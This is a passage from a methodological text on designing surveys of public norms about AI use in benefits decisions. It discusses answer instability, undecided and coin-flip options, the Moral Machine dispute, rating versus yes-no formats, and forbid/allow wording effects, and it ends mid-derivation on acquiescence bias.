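Two answers per person are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Agreement of 77 percent could mean that everyone has a 13 percent chance of departing from their usual answer each time, or that 54 percent of people always give the same answer and 46 percent choose either answer with equal probability. Asking the same people many times can distinguish these cases. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

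The participants judged 60 pairs of invented patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed data from the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who had given at least half of the requested answers.

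Some of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer. In one, the first patient would gain more years of life, had been waiting longer and had more elderly relatives to support, while the second patient's only advantage was being able to work more hours. Nearly everyone chose the first patient, and stability was about 99 percent. In Study Two, stability was 86 to 88 percent for the three pairs that divided the participants.

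These percentages are not repeat agreement. Boerstler and colleagues measured how often a person gave whichever answer that person gave more often. Someone who chose the same patient in eight out of ten presentations was 80 percent stable. If a person's stability is s, the chance that two of their answers agree is:

s² + (1 − s)²

For someone with 86 percent stability, repeat agreement is about 76 percent. But stability varied between people, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, which raises average agreement by twice the variance, or 4 points. An average stability of 86 percent therefore corresponds to repeat agreement of roughly 76 to 80 percent, very close to the 77 percent for political choices. Comparing the two published figures directly would wrongly suggest that people's answers are much more stable about kidneys than about politics.

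Participants also differed in how stable their answers were. If everyone had a 14 percent chance of switching each time, about 22 percent of people would give the same answer ten times in a row, and only 5 percent would do so twenty times. Participants in Study Two saw each repeated pair roughly ten to twenty times. For each disputed pair, between 15 and 23 participants (roughly 30 to 40 percent) never changed their answer, while a few others were close to 50 percent stability. Disputed cases therefore seem to divide people into some with firm views and others who waver a lot, and a single switching rate doesn't describe either group well.

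The same people were almost perfectly consistent on the obvious cases, so their wavering on the others did not reflect a general lack of opinion. To find out what made those other cases difficult, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. People switched their answers more when the two scores were close. The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain the switching, since the obvious pair described above differed on all five.

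Difficult choices also took longer. In one disputed pair, people took an average of 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they departed from it. This is compatible with the finding that hasty people switch more, because some people switch after barely reading the question, and others switch because they have thought about it and still find it a close call. Discarding fast answers removes only the first group.

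Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with a larger sample of 404 people, who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers estimated each person's weights only from pairs that were not repeated, so the switches could not influence the weights, and again found more switching on close calls. Only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks stayed for at least three sessions. If less consistent people were more likely to leave, the true rate of switching is higher.

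### Slips, or a change of mind

A person may change their answer by accident or because they now weigh the features differently. To look for changes in weighting, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then used the models to predict that person's choice in every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, two models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction 80 percent of the time on average. Models of two different people agreed only slightly less often, 73 percent of the time.

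Even a consistent person would not reach 100 percent, because 60 answers are too few to fit an exact model. The researchers simulated someone who always followed the same strict rule, and the models fitted to that person's answers agreed 89 percent of the time. They took the gap between this and the 80 percent for real people as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But the gap could also come from people who keep the same rule and make random slips, since the simulated person never slipped.

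Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change. The models agreed less the more time had passed between the sessions. Random slips should be just as common after one day as after ten, so they would not produce this pattern. Some participants also seemed to rely on fewer features over time. They might have thought carefully about what matters, or they might just have grown tired of comparing patients.

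Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked more directly whether people change their moral judgements for a reason. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by sacrificing one, and gave them the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with a neutral midpoint. On average, 14 percent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, with a range of 8 to 20 percent across the dilemmas. Those who switched sides moved more than three and a half points on average.

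Another 11 percent or so moved onto or off the midpoint. With a forced yes-no question, some of these moves would probably have been switches too, so the 14 percent is not directly comparable with the 23 percent in Jenke and King's surveys.

If people had changed their minds after reflection, the new judgement should have lasted. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by asking 241 of the participants a third time. Those who had switched sides on a dilemma were more likely than others to switch again. Only about 19 percent of the switches between the first two rounds came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind.

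A survey of norms ought to treat the two kinds of change differently. If respondents have thought harder about benefits decisions and changed their minds, their later answers are a better guide to what they consider right. If they have only wavered, neither answer deserves priority, and an average of several answers is more reliable than either one. Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which kind of change has happened. A researcher who repeats a vignette after a week could ask people who switched to explain why, though some may invent a reason on the spot.

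### When switching depends on the case

The standard correction uses one switching error for the whole survey. It strictly requires only that the error is unrelated to people's preferences, but a constant error is the simplest way to meet that condition. The kidney studies suggest the error is not always constant, because people switched about 1 percent of the time on obvious cases and 12 to 14 percent on disputed ones.

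Clayton and colleagues looked for such variation and found little. In one test, people chose between news articles with different sources and headlines, and the researchers measured agreement for each of the 48 possible pairs in two samples. If some pairs were harder, the same ones should have had low agreement in both samples. Agreement in the two samples had a correlation of 0.23, which could easily be due to chance. But with about 50 answers per pair in one sample and 100 in the other, each estimate had a margin of error of roughly 8 to 12 points, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

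The two sets of results may not conflict. Clayton and colleagues changed agreement with highly artificial examples, but they regard these as too extreme to matter in practice. Boerstler and colleagues deliberately included pairs with an obvious answer, which are rare when a computer combines many features at random. Obvious cases may be more common among single vignettes with yes-no answers. For example, nearly everyone might accept a human decision on a small payment if it comes with an explanation and a chance to appeal.

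A simple calculation shows what happens if a researcher applies one correction to both kinds of case. Suppose that everyone would accept one vignette and that half of the public would accept another, with switching errors of 1 and 14 percent:

| | Clear case | Disputed case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True acceptance share | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Recorded share | 99% | 50% | 49 points |
| After one pooled correction | 107% | 50% | 57 points |
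| After separate corrections | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

When the questions are repeated, 98 percent of answers match for the clear case and 76 percent for the disputed one. The average is 87 percent, which gives a pooled switching error of 7 percent. The recorded gap between the cases was only 1 point too small, but correcting it with the pooled error makes it 7 points too large. This is because the correction adjusts the clear case for errors that hardly anyone made, while the disputed case stays at 50 percent whatever the switching error.

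In this example, the researcher would notice a problem because a share of 107 percent is impossible. If everyone switches 13 percent of the time, every recorded share should fall between 13 and 87 percent, apart from chance variation. A vignette with 95 percent acceptance is therefore evidence against a constant error of that size, even if the researcher did not repeat that vignette.

But the mistake can go unnoticed. If the true share in the clear case is 90 percent instead of 100, the pooled correction gives a gap of 46 points when the true gap is 40, and both corrected shares look plausible. The correction can also be too small. For two disputed vignettes with true shares of 60 and 40 percent, the recorded gap is about 14 points, and the pooled correction raises it only to 17, when the true gap is 20. An error that varies by case in this way can change the ranking of the attributes, which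 a constant error would not do.

### Adding repeats to the benefits survey

The benefits researcher can easily add the repeat test by showing each respondent's first vignette again as a ninth. If the order of the vignettes is random, about 59 of the 940 respondents will repeat each of the sixteen vignettes. Across all 940 repeats, an agreement rate of 77 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 points. Because of this uncertainty alone, the corrected effect could be anywhere from about 28 to 32 points.

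Fifty-nine repeats are too few to estimate a separate switching error for every vignette, since the margin of error would be about 11 points. The researcher can instead group the vignettes, for example by separating those that nearly everyone accepts or rejects from those that divide the public. If agreement between first and repeat answers differs clearly between the groups, the researcher should correct each vignette's share using its group's error before calculating the attribute effects.

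Inviting a random part of the sample back after a week to answer the same questions would also be worthwhile. If their answers match about as often as repeated answers within the survey, most of the switching is momentary. If they match much less often, some people have probably changed their minds, and it would be a mistake to correct their answers as if they were slips.

Readers can still get a rough estimate of how stable answers are in a published survey that repeated no questions. Clayton and colleagues compared how often answers agreed between pairs of tasks that differed on many attributes and pairs that differed on fewer, then extended a line through the results to pairs with no differences. For all eight studies, the estimate was close to the agreement they had measured directly. The method works less well for the benefits design, where any two vignettes in a deck differ on either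 two or four attributes, so the line would be fitted to only two points.

Removing people who answer inconsistently improves agreement but can bias the survey. Jenke and King asked respondents how preoccupied they had been with worries just before they started. Of those who were not preoccupied at all, 21 percent changed their answer to the repeated question, compared with about 34 percent of those who were very preoccupied. Jenke and King suggest using this question, along with very short response times, to decide whom to filter out, but warn that the results then apply only to the people who remain. They note that people in poverty are often preoccupied with money. In a survey about housing support, the filter could therefore remove many of the people who depend on it, so the researcher would do better to keep them and report claimants' repeat agreement separately.

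## Choosing the answers people may give

Some of the people who switch between yes and no may not have wanted to give either answer. A person who is torn about AI in the benefits office might say "unsure" every time if the survey allowed it. Someone else might want to say how strongly they approve, or that they would prefer a different system. No answer format captures all of this:

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
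|---|---|---|
| Forced yes-no | Whether the respondent would allow the system if pressed | How strongly they feel, and whether they had a view at all |
| Yes-no with "unsure" or "it depends" | How many people have no settled verdict | Which way those people lean |
| Rating scale | How strongly people approve or disapprove | The point at which approval becomes permission |
| Paired forced choice | Which of two systems the respondent prefers | Whether they would accept either one |

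### Counting people who don't choose

"Unsure" and "it depends" mean different things, so a survey should offer them separately. Someone who has never thought about benefits decisions is unsure. Another person might let AI decide only if it made no more mistakes than officials do. That person has a clear view, and "it depends" is the accurate answer. If many people choose it, the vignette probably leaves out an important fact.

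The researcher must then decide how to count these people. Suppose 100 people judge each of two benefits systems:

| | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| A human advised by AI | 45 | 30 | 25 |

If the researcher leaves out unsure respondents, which assumes that they would have divided between yes and no like everyone else, the human-led system has an acceptance share of 60 percent and the attribute effect is 22.5 points. If the researcher counts each of them as half a yes and half a no, which assumes that they were equally likely to choose either, the share is 57.5 percent and the effect is 17.5 points. If only a yes counts as acceptance, the share is 45 percent, which falls below a 50 percent cut-off, and the effect is 15 points.

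McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested both assumptions. They gave people 15 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and described each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient. Another 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers. The researchers then counted how many votes went to the more popular patient in each pair:

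| | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| People had to choose | 83% |
| People could flip a coin; coin flips left out | 89% |
| People could flip a coin; coin flips split equally | 77% |

Neither way of counting reproduces the forced answers. The total would reach 83 percent only if about 71 percent of the coin flips went to the more popular patient. Many of the people who flipped a coin therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient, but not to have considered that a good enough reason for deciding who gets the kidney. The evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests, because only 122 people took part and the statistical test treated all their answers as independent.

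A forced choice can turn a trivial difference into a near-unanimous preference. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less, but most flipped a coin when that was an option.

### Why people are undecided

People can be undecided for several reasons, and McElfresh and colleagues turned some of them into mathematical models. In the simplest, people are undecided when the two patients seem about equally deserving. The person gives each patient a value u, and every possible answer gets a score:

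score for choosing patient A = u(A) − u(B)

score for choosing patient B = u(B) − u(A)

score for flipping a coin = λ

The number λ (lambda) differs from person to person. The higher it is, the larger the difference between the patients must be before the person will choose. The model adds random noise to every score, and the person gives the answer with the highest total. The researchers assume a kind of noise that makes the probability of each answer proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If A is worth half a unit more than B and λ is 1, the person chooses A 33 percent of the time, B 12 percent of the time and a coin flip 55 percent of the time.

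In the model, if the survey doesn't allow coin flips, this person's preference can also produce different answers depending on what they do when undecided. If they pick a patient at random, A gets 60 percent of their answers. If they reconsider until they settle on someone, A gets 73 percent.

Other models cover people who can't decide because both patients are very deserving, because neither is, or because each is better in some respect. To compare the models, McElfresh and colleagues recruited two new groups of 132 people, who each judged 40 pairs. Only one group could flip a coin. No single model fitted most people. Among the 106 who flipped a coin at least once, the model based on small differences fitted best for 27 percent, and the model based on two very deserving patients fitted best for 21 percent. With so few answers from each person, some of these matches are probably accidental.

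However, both groups gave similar weights to the patients' features. With or without the coin, people favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents. The choice of answers therefore seems to be less of a problem for researchers who want to know which attributes matter than for those who want to know how many people would approve a particular decision.

In the benefits survey, a respondent might be undecided because a system is only just acceptable, or because it combines something they like, such as a right of appeal, with something they dislike, such as a decision by AI alone. A follow-up question about their reasons could distinguish these two cases.

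A coin-flip option can also reveal a difference between people and AI systems that forced choices would hide. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models the same kind of choice and found that they rarely flipped the coin. The models still tended to choose a patient when the researchers replaced the coin flip with options such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney.

### The Moral Machine dispute

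The best-known argument about a missing third option concerns driverless cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported results from a website that showed visitors a driverless car about to have a fatal accident. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 accidents. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

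The accidents varied nine attributes. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the results:

| Visitors tended to spare | Attribute effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 58 points |
| More lives over fewer | 51 points |
| The young over the old | 49 points |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 35 points |
| People of high status over people of low status | 35 points |
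| The fit over the unfit | 16 points |
| Women over men | 12 points |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 10 points |
| Whoever the car would miss by staying on course | 6 points |

Awad and colleagues did not argue that governments should simply follow these preferences. A German ethics commission had already ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. The researchers thought policymakers who agreed with the commission should at least prepare to explain themselves when a car killed a child to save an older person.

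Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the website could hardly detect people who wanted cars to ignore personal features. They asked Americans and Britons eight questions about how to program driverless cars, each about a single attribute. The 1,129 people in one group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The 1,223 people in the other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7 percent chose to save women, while 97.9 percent of the second group chose equal treatment.

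Bigman and Gray's forced answers match the Moral Machine's results in the direction of the preference for women but not in its size, although Bigman and Gray write that the match is close. If every Moral Machine decision about gender set women against men, an effect of 12 points means that visitors saved the women about 56 percent of the time. The sizes probably differ because Bigman and Gray asked about gender on its own, so a very slight preference was enough to determine the answer, while visitors to the Moral Machine website could decide on other grounds, such as who was crossing legally.

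The third option also changed people's answers about age. When they had to choose, 96.1 percent saved children over elderly people. When they could also choose equal treatment, 77.3 percent did so, 22.2 percent saved the children and 0.5 percent saved the elderly. Among those who still took a side, 98 percent chose the children, close to the earlier share. The forced choice therefore showed correctly which side was more popular, but not that most people would rather not take a side.

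### The wording of the third option

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answered that the third option, "treat equally", was attractive partly because, unlike the other two, it did not mention killing. They pointed out that the same policy could be described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had anticipated some of this, and in a second study they reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities of the 843 participants still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent). But Awad and colleagues noted that on half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study. The new wording probably explains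 much of this drop, but the change in samples may also have contributed. The first study used British and American samples chosen to resemble the population, while the second used an American online panel.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that visitors to the Moral Machine could open after judging the 13 accidents. The page had nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could put it in the middle. The answers of the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider confirmed the strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally. On four attributes, including gender and fitness, visitors' choices in the accidents had shown weak preferences, but the most common slider position was equal treatment.

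Status was the exception. Visitors' choices had favoured people of high status as strongly as they favoured people crossing legally, but the most common slider answer was to treat high and low status equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may have revealed a bias that these visitors would not want a car to act on.

The sliders are weaker evidence than the number of users suggests, because each one started at the website's estimate of the visitor's preference. The website based that estimate on the 13 decisions the visitor had just made. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people were reluctant to contradict themselves. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the people who had moved each slider, but those people had also seen the starting position.

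Even so, the two teams agree on more than their exchange suggests, and they disagree mainly about age. Both found that people want to save more lives and to ignore gender, fitness and status. In Bigman and Gray's second study, a small majority also preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

Awad and colleagues argue that anyone who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices, for example by always staying on course. Many people did not. If 77 percent of visitors had ignored age and nearly all the others had saved the young, the effect of age would have been about 22 points, but it was 49. Unless the website's visitors were very unlike Bigman and Gray's respondents, many people who say that cars should treat young and old equally will save the child when they have to choose.

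### Equality without a rule

One reason may be that "treat equally" does not tell the car what to do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (*Analysis*, 2025), Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman argue that people who choose this option want impartiality. They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial when certain considerations do not influence it. A car that ignores gender still has to hit someone, so it needs a further rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two options.

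These rules can lead to different results. In one of their examples, a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. All three rules ignore age, but a car that always stays on course would kill both. The ambiguity also affects the earlier results. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7 percent chose to treat a larger and a smaller group equally. If that meant choosing at random, the car would kill the larger group half the time, though hardly anyone says they want to save fewer people.

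Paulo and colleagues replaced the vague option with specific rules. They gave 102 people dilemmas involving a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each participant judged every dilemma three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. Participants chose the impartial rule 68 percent of the time overall. They chose staying on course 76 percent of the time, choosing at random 67 percent, and alternating 61 percent. Some of those who chose staying on course may have cared more about keeping the car from actively killing someone than about impartiality.

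Put together, the three studies show how support for equal treatment depends on the description:

| Third option | Ignoring gender | Ignoring age |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" | 98% | 77% |
| Decide who lives and dies without considering personal features | 93% | 61% |
| A specific rule, such as staying on course | 90% | 41% |

The samples differ and the last one is small, so the exact drops are uncertain, though the pattern is plausible. Nearly everyone wants cars to ignore gender, however the researcher describes it, but support for ignoring age falls by almost half once people read what the car would do.

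### What carries over to yes-no answers

In a paired choice, people cannot reject both options. Miller and Ziegler (2024), in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*, show in theory that letting people abstain can change both the size and the sign of attribute effects. Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of people slightly prefer a human-led benefits system to AI alone but would accept neither, while 40 percent want AI alone and would accept nothing else. If everyone must choose, the human-led system wins 60 to 40. If people can abstain, AI alone wins 40 to 0.

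Miller and Ziegler also examined this in experiments. Under their published plan for one of them (Miller and Ziegler 2022), people are randomly assigned either to a group that must choose one of two news stories or to a group that may also choose neither. The better format depends on the situation the researcher wants to study. A "neither" option makes sense for news stories, because a reader can skip both, but not for an unavoidable accident in which a driverless car cannot avoid both groups of people. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, likewise points out that researchers use these experiments for two purposes, only one of which is to uncover preferences.

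Yes-no answers about single vignettes largely avoid this problem, because people who reject both systems can say no to each. They also don't magnify trivial preferences in the same way. Someone who thinks a human official makes a system very slightly better will choose the system with the official in every pair where the two are otherwise alike. In a yes-no survey, the same person will usually give the same answer with or without the official, unless the system was almost acceptable without one.

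Vague options are a problem in vignettes too, because an attribute's levels can be as vague as "treat equally". For example, respondents may approve of a human official advised by AI because they imagine someone who reads every file carefully. Some might say no if the vignette added that the official spends two minutes on each case.

A yes-no format also gives respondents no way to say that nobody should make this kind of decision by survey. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people facing moral choices did not want to "play god" and preferred someone else to take responsibility. In a survey about AI and benefits, some respondents may think that the courts or parliament should decide what to allow. They might answer "unsure", but asking them directly whether someone else should decide would be more informative.

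### A yes as a rating above a threshold

The researcher could ask people to rate how acceptable each system is instead of asking for a yes or no. Ratings and yes-no answers may be related as in the logistic model described earlier, where a person says yes when their support for a system passes a threshold that can differ between people.

Two people can support a system equally and still give different yes-no answers about whether to allow it. Suppose a claimant and a taxpayer both rate letting AI decide alone at 6 out of 10. The claimant, whose rent is at stake, would allow it only at a rating of 8 or higher, while the taxpayer would accept a 5. A rating survey would record their equal support, but only a yes-no survey would show that the taxpayer would allow the system and the claimant would not.

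The threshold also affects how large an attribute effect appears. Suppose that support minus threshold follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and that having a human decide adds half a unit of support for either kind of payment. Also suppose that AI alone is exactly at the threshold on average for housing support, and one and a half units above it for small payments. The acceptance shares are then:

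| | AI alone | A human advised by AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing support | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| Small payment | 93% | 98% | 4 points |

Support rises by half a unit in both cases, but this changes many more answers about housing support, where many people are close to the threshold between no and yes, than about small payments, where few are. The researcher therefore finds an interaction of about 15 points and may wrongly conclude that people care much more about human decisions when the stakes are high.

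Yes-no answers can also hide a real interaction. Acceptance rises by about 15 points whether support rises 0.4 units from the threshold or 1.5 units from a point one unit above it. A researcher comparing acceptance shares would find no interaction, although support rises almost four times as much in the second case.

Whether the 15-point interaction is misleading depends on the question. An official who wants to know where a human decision would win over the most people should use the acceptance shares, which correctly identify housing support. A researcher studying what people value should not infer from these shares that a human matters more to people when the stakes are higher. Testing that would require a rating, or a statistical model that assumes something about the shape of the bell curve.

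Ratings also have limits. Someone who already rates a system 5 out of 5 cannot go higher when the researcher adds a way to appeal its decisions, so effects shrink near the ends of this scale too. People also use the numbers differently, and they may see the step from 2 to 3 as larger than the step from 4 to 5. Most importantly, a rating does not show what the respondent would permit. An average of 3.4 out of 5 could come from a public that would mostly allow the system or from one that would mostly ban it.

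### Ratings and choices in the hiring study

The study of automated hiring by Wang and colleagues is useful here because job seekers both chose between systems and rated them. The choices gave these attribute effects:

| Change to the hiring system | Effect on being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| A human decides after AI has screened applicants, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
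| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 points |
| Rejected applicants can get a human review | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 points |
| Applicants receive an explanation | +12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 points |

The effect of an appeal on job seekers changed by only 0.1 points between the lowest and highest error rates. If they valued appeals only for correcting errors, the effect should have been larger when the system made more mistakes. They may value an appeal partly for its own sake, though they may also doubt that appeals work well in a system that makes many mistakes.

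The attributes' effects came in much the same order in the five-point acceptability ratings as in the choices. Each effect had the same sign in both, and the rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. With so few effects to rank, this means only a few adjacent effects swapped places. Some were nearly tied anyway, such as those of an explanation and of a human evaluation from the start.

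This agreement is partly a product of the design. Respondents made their choice and gave both ratings on the same screen, so someone who had just chosen System A would naturally rate it higher. A stricter test would randomly assign one group to choose and another to rate. Treger (2025), in *Changing the lens*, argues that the results of conjoint experiments depend on whether the researcher analyses choices or ratings, and that many studies use or report only the forced choices.

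When a human made the decision after AI suggestions, job seekers chose the system 60 percent of the time. Because they were choosing between pairs of systems, this figure doesn't measure how many found such a system acceptable. When Wang and colleagues asked whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, the average answer was 2.85 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint.

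The study also contains a real example of the threshold problem. Having a human involved made a system 28.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen when it wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants, but only 23.9 points more likely when it wrongly rejected 30 percent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the threshold problem can produce such a drop even if people don't lose faith in human involvement when a system makes many mistakes.

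In a paired choice, the other system serves as the threshold, and few systems with a 30 percent error rate can beat their rival. The published averages imply approximately these shares:

| Wrongful rejections | AI alone chosen | Human involved chosen | Difference | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 74% | 28.5 points | 3.4 |
| 30% | 20% | 44% | 23.9 points | 3.1 |

Human involvement multiplies the odds of being chosen by roughly the same number at both error rates. When Wang and colleagues used a logistic model, which works with odds, the interaction between human involvement and error rate was no longer distinguishable from chance. An apparent tendency for appeals to matter more when a human is involved also disappeared. The team sensibly did not conclude that human involvement loses value as errors rise. A benefits researcher who finds an interaction should run the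 same check and report whether the result depends on the scale.

### The case for forcing an answer

The strongest practical reason to force a yes-no answer is that the benefits office must eventually either use the system or not. Voters in a referendum also choose between two options, though they can abstain. If 40 percent of respondents say "it depends," the survey may describe public opinion accurately but give the office very little guidance.

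A forced choice also prevents people from avoiding a hard question. Many respondents would probably choose "unsure" if it were offered, to save effort or to avoid admitting an unpopular view. Awad and colleagues object to the equality option for a related reason, that it lets people give the answer that sounds best. The Moral Machine's result on status suggests that forced choices can bring out preferences that people would not openly state.

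But a preference that people disown is a poor basis for a norm. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forces visitors to choose between black and white people. The results might show a racial bias, but they would not show that people want cars that discriminate by race. A psychologist studying bias has good reason to force the choice, but a government asking what AI should be allowed to do wants to know which rules people endorse when they can see the alternatives.

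Bigman and Gray's third study suggests that forcing people to choose was not the main problem. The study asked 993 people which of two kinds of car should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other also used personal features such as age and gender. The car that ignored personal features was chosen by 89.9 percent of participants. A forced choice can therefore detect a wish for equal treatment if equal treatment is one of the options.

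Two options can also be better than a scale for finding a limit. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, wanted to know how many innocent travellers Finns would let an automated system flag as possible criminals. They thought a five-point scale was too coarse to distinguish, say, 10 false alarms from 11. So they showed each of 1,550 people a random number of false alarms, from 1 to 30 among 200 passengers, and asked them to prioritise either catching criminals or protecting innocent people's privacy. For someone who saw 10 false alarms, the researchers took the limit to be above 10 if the person chose catching criminals and below 10 if they chose privacy.

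Wernick and colleagues combined all the answers and estimated a limit of about 26 false alarms among 200 air passengers and 22 among 200 ferry passengers. These figures are less certain than they look because nobody saw more than 30 false alarms, so the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how limits vary among people who would tolerate more. The options also described general priorities, so a person who always puts security first would give the same answer whatever the number. A better question about the benefits office would be whether it should use a system that wrongly rejects a stated number of applicants, with the number varied at random.

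A survey can let people hesitate and still get a yes or no from everyone. In the benefits survey, a random half of the 940 respondents could be offered only yes and no, while the other half could also choose "it depends" or "unsure". Anyone who chose one of these would then be asked, "If the office had to decide today, should it allow this?" The researcher could check whether acceptance was similar in the two halves, and count how many people in the second half said yes only when pressed. If 60 percent accept a system but a third of them did so only when pressed, the office should know that before it claims public support.

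Each respondent could rate the same system from 1 to 5 at the end, after the repeated ninth vignette, so that the rating doesn't influence the earlier answers. With 940 pairs of answers, the researcher could find the rating at which most people start to say yes, and whether claimants set a higher threshold than everyone else.

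## Controlling question wording and order

The benefits survey asks "Should this use of AI be allowed?", but it could instead ask whether the government should forbid it. A yes to one question should mean a no to the other, but many people don't answer that way. Their answers can also depend on which vignette, attribute or answer option comes first. If a norm appears in one version of a questionnaire but not in another with the same meaning, it is partly an effect of the wording or order.

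### "Not allow" and "forbid"

Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes the classic experiment, which Donald Rugg published in 1941. A random half of an American sample answered whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half answered whether it should forbid them. Seventy-five percent of the first group would not allow the speeches, but only 54 percent of the second would forbid them.

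The gap does not always appear. In 1989, the General Social Survey ran the same test on two topics. On marriages between Black and white people, 32 percent said the law should not allow them, while 19 percent said it should forbid them. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were 35 and 34 percent. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) summarises Holleman's earlier meta-analysis of such experiments, which found that people generally lean towards "no" whether asked about allowing or forbidding. The average gap is large, but it varies greatly between studies and sometimes reverses.

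Indifference may explain part of it. Hippler and Schwarz (1986) argue in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* that people who don't care either way want neither to allow something nor to forbid it, so they say no to both. Their evidence comes from four experiments with 1,008 German adults. On this account, Rugg's figures would mean that 25 percent wanted to allow the speeches, 54 percent wanted to forbid them, and 21 percent wanted neither.

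Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, found in two experiments that questions using "forbid" and "allow" measure the same attitude. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concludes that the verb affects how people with similar attitudes translate them into a yes or a no. "Forbid" is a strong word, and someone may dislike a practice without wanting a ban. The cutoff between yes and no therefore seems to fall at a different point on the same scale for each question.

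The choice of verb should depend on the decision the survey will inform, because neither line is the correct one. If the benefits office may use any tool the law does not prohibit, the political question is whether to forbid AI decisions. If it needs new legal authority, the question is whether to allow them. A government that reports "most people would not forbid this" as "most people approve of this" counts indifferent people as supporters.

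The verb may also change how people think about the information they read. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those who considered whether to forbid the practice moved further from their original opinion than those who considered whether to allow it. In one experiment, the forbid group also judged the two sides' arguments more evenly. Vignettes contain facts instead of arguments, so the benefits survey may not show the same effects. But a researcher who uses both verbs should compare the attribute effects as well as the acceptance shares.

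### Measuring acquiescence with a split sample

Acquiescence works against the preference for "no" because it adds yes answers to both questions. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes 2023 experiments in which Hill and Roberts gave random groups opposite versions of the same yes-no questions about politics. They found that yes-saying can raise the estimated number of believers in some conspiracy theories by half or more. The article also attributes one pattern in their data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents and warns that attention checks do not fully solve the problem.

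The benefits researcher can't borrow a correction from another survey. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity (2026)* finds that the size of the bias varies with the sample and with what the questions measure. The researcher has to estimate it, usually by splitting the sample.

Suppose researchers ask a random half of respondents whether the government should allow the human-led system, and 62 percent say yes. They ask the other half whether the government should forbid it, and 50 percent say yes. Without bias, the two shares would add up to 100 percent. They add up to 112, so if the two halves are alike, at least 12 percent of people would say yes to whichever question they got.

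Let A be the true acceptance share and b the number of points that yes-saying adds to each question. Then:

A + b = 62

(100 − A) + b = 50

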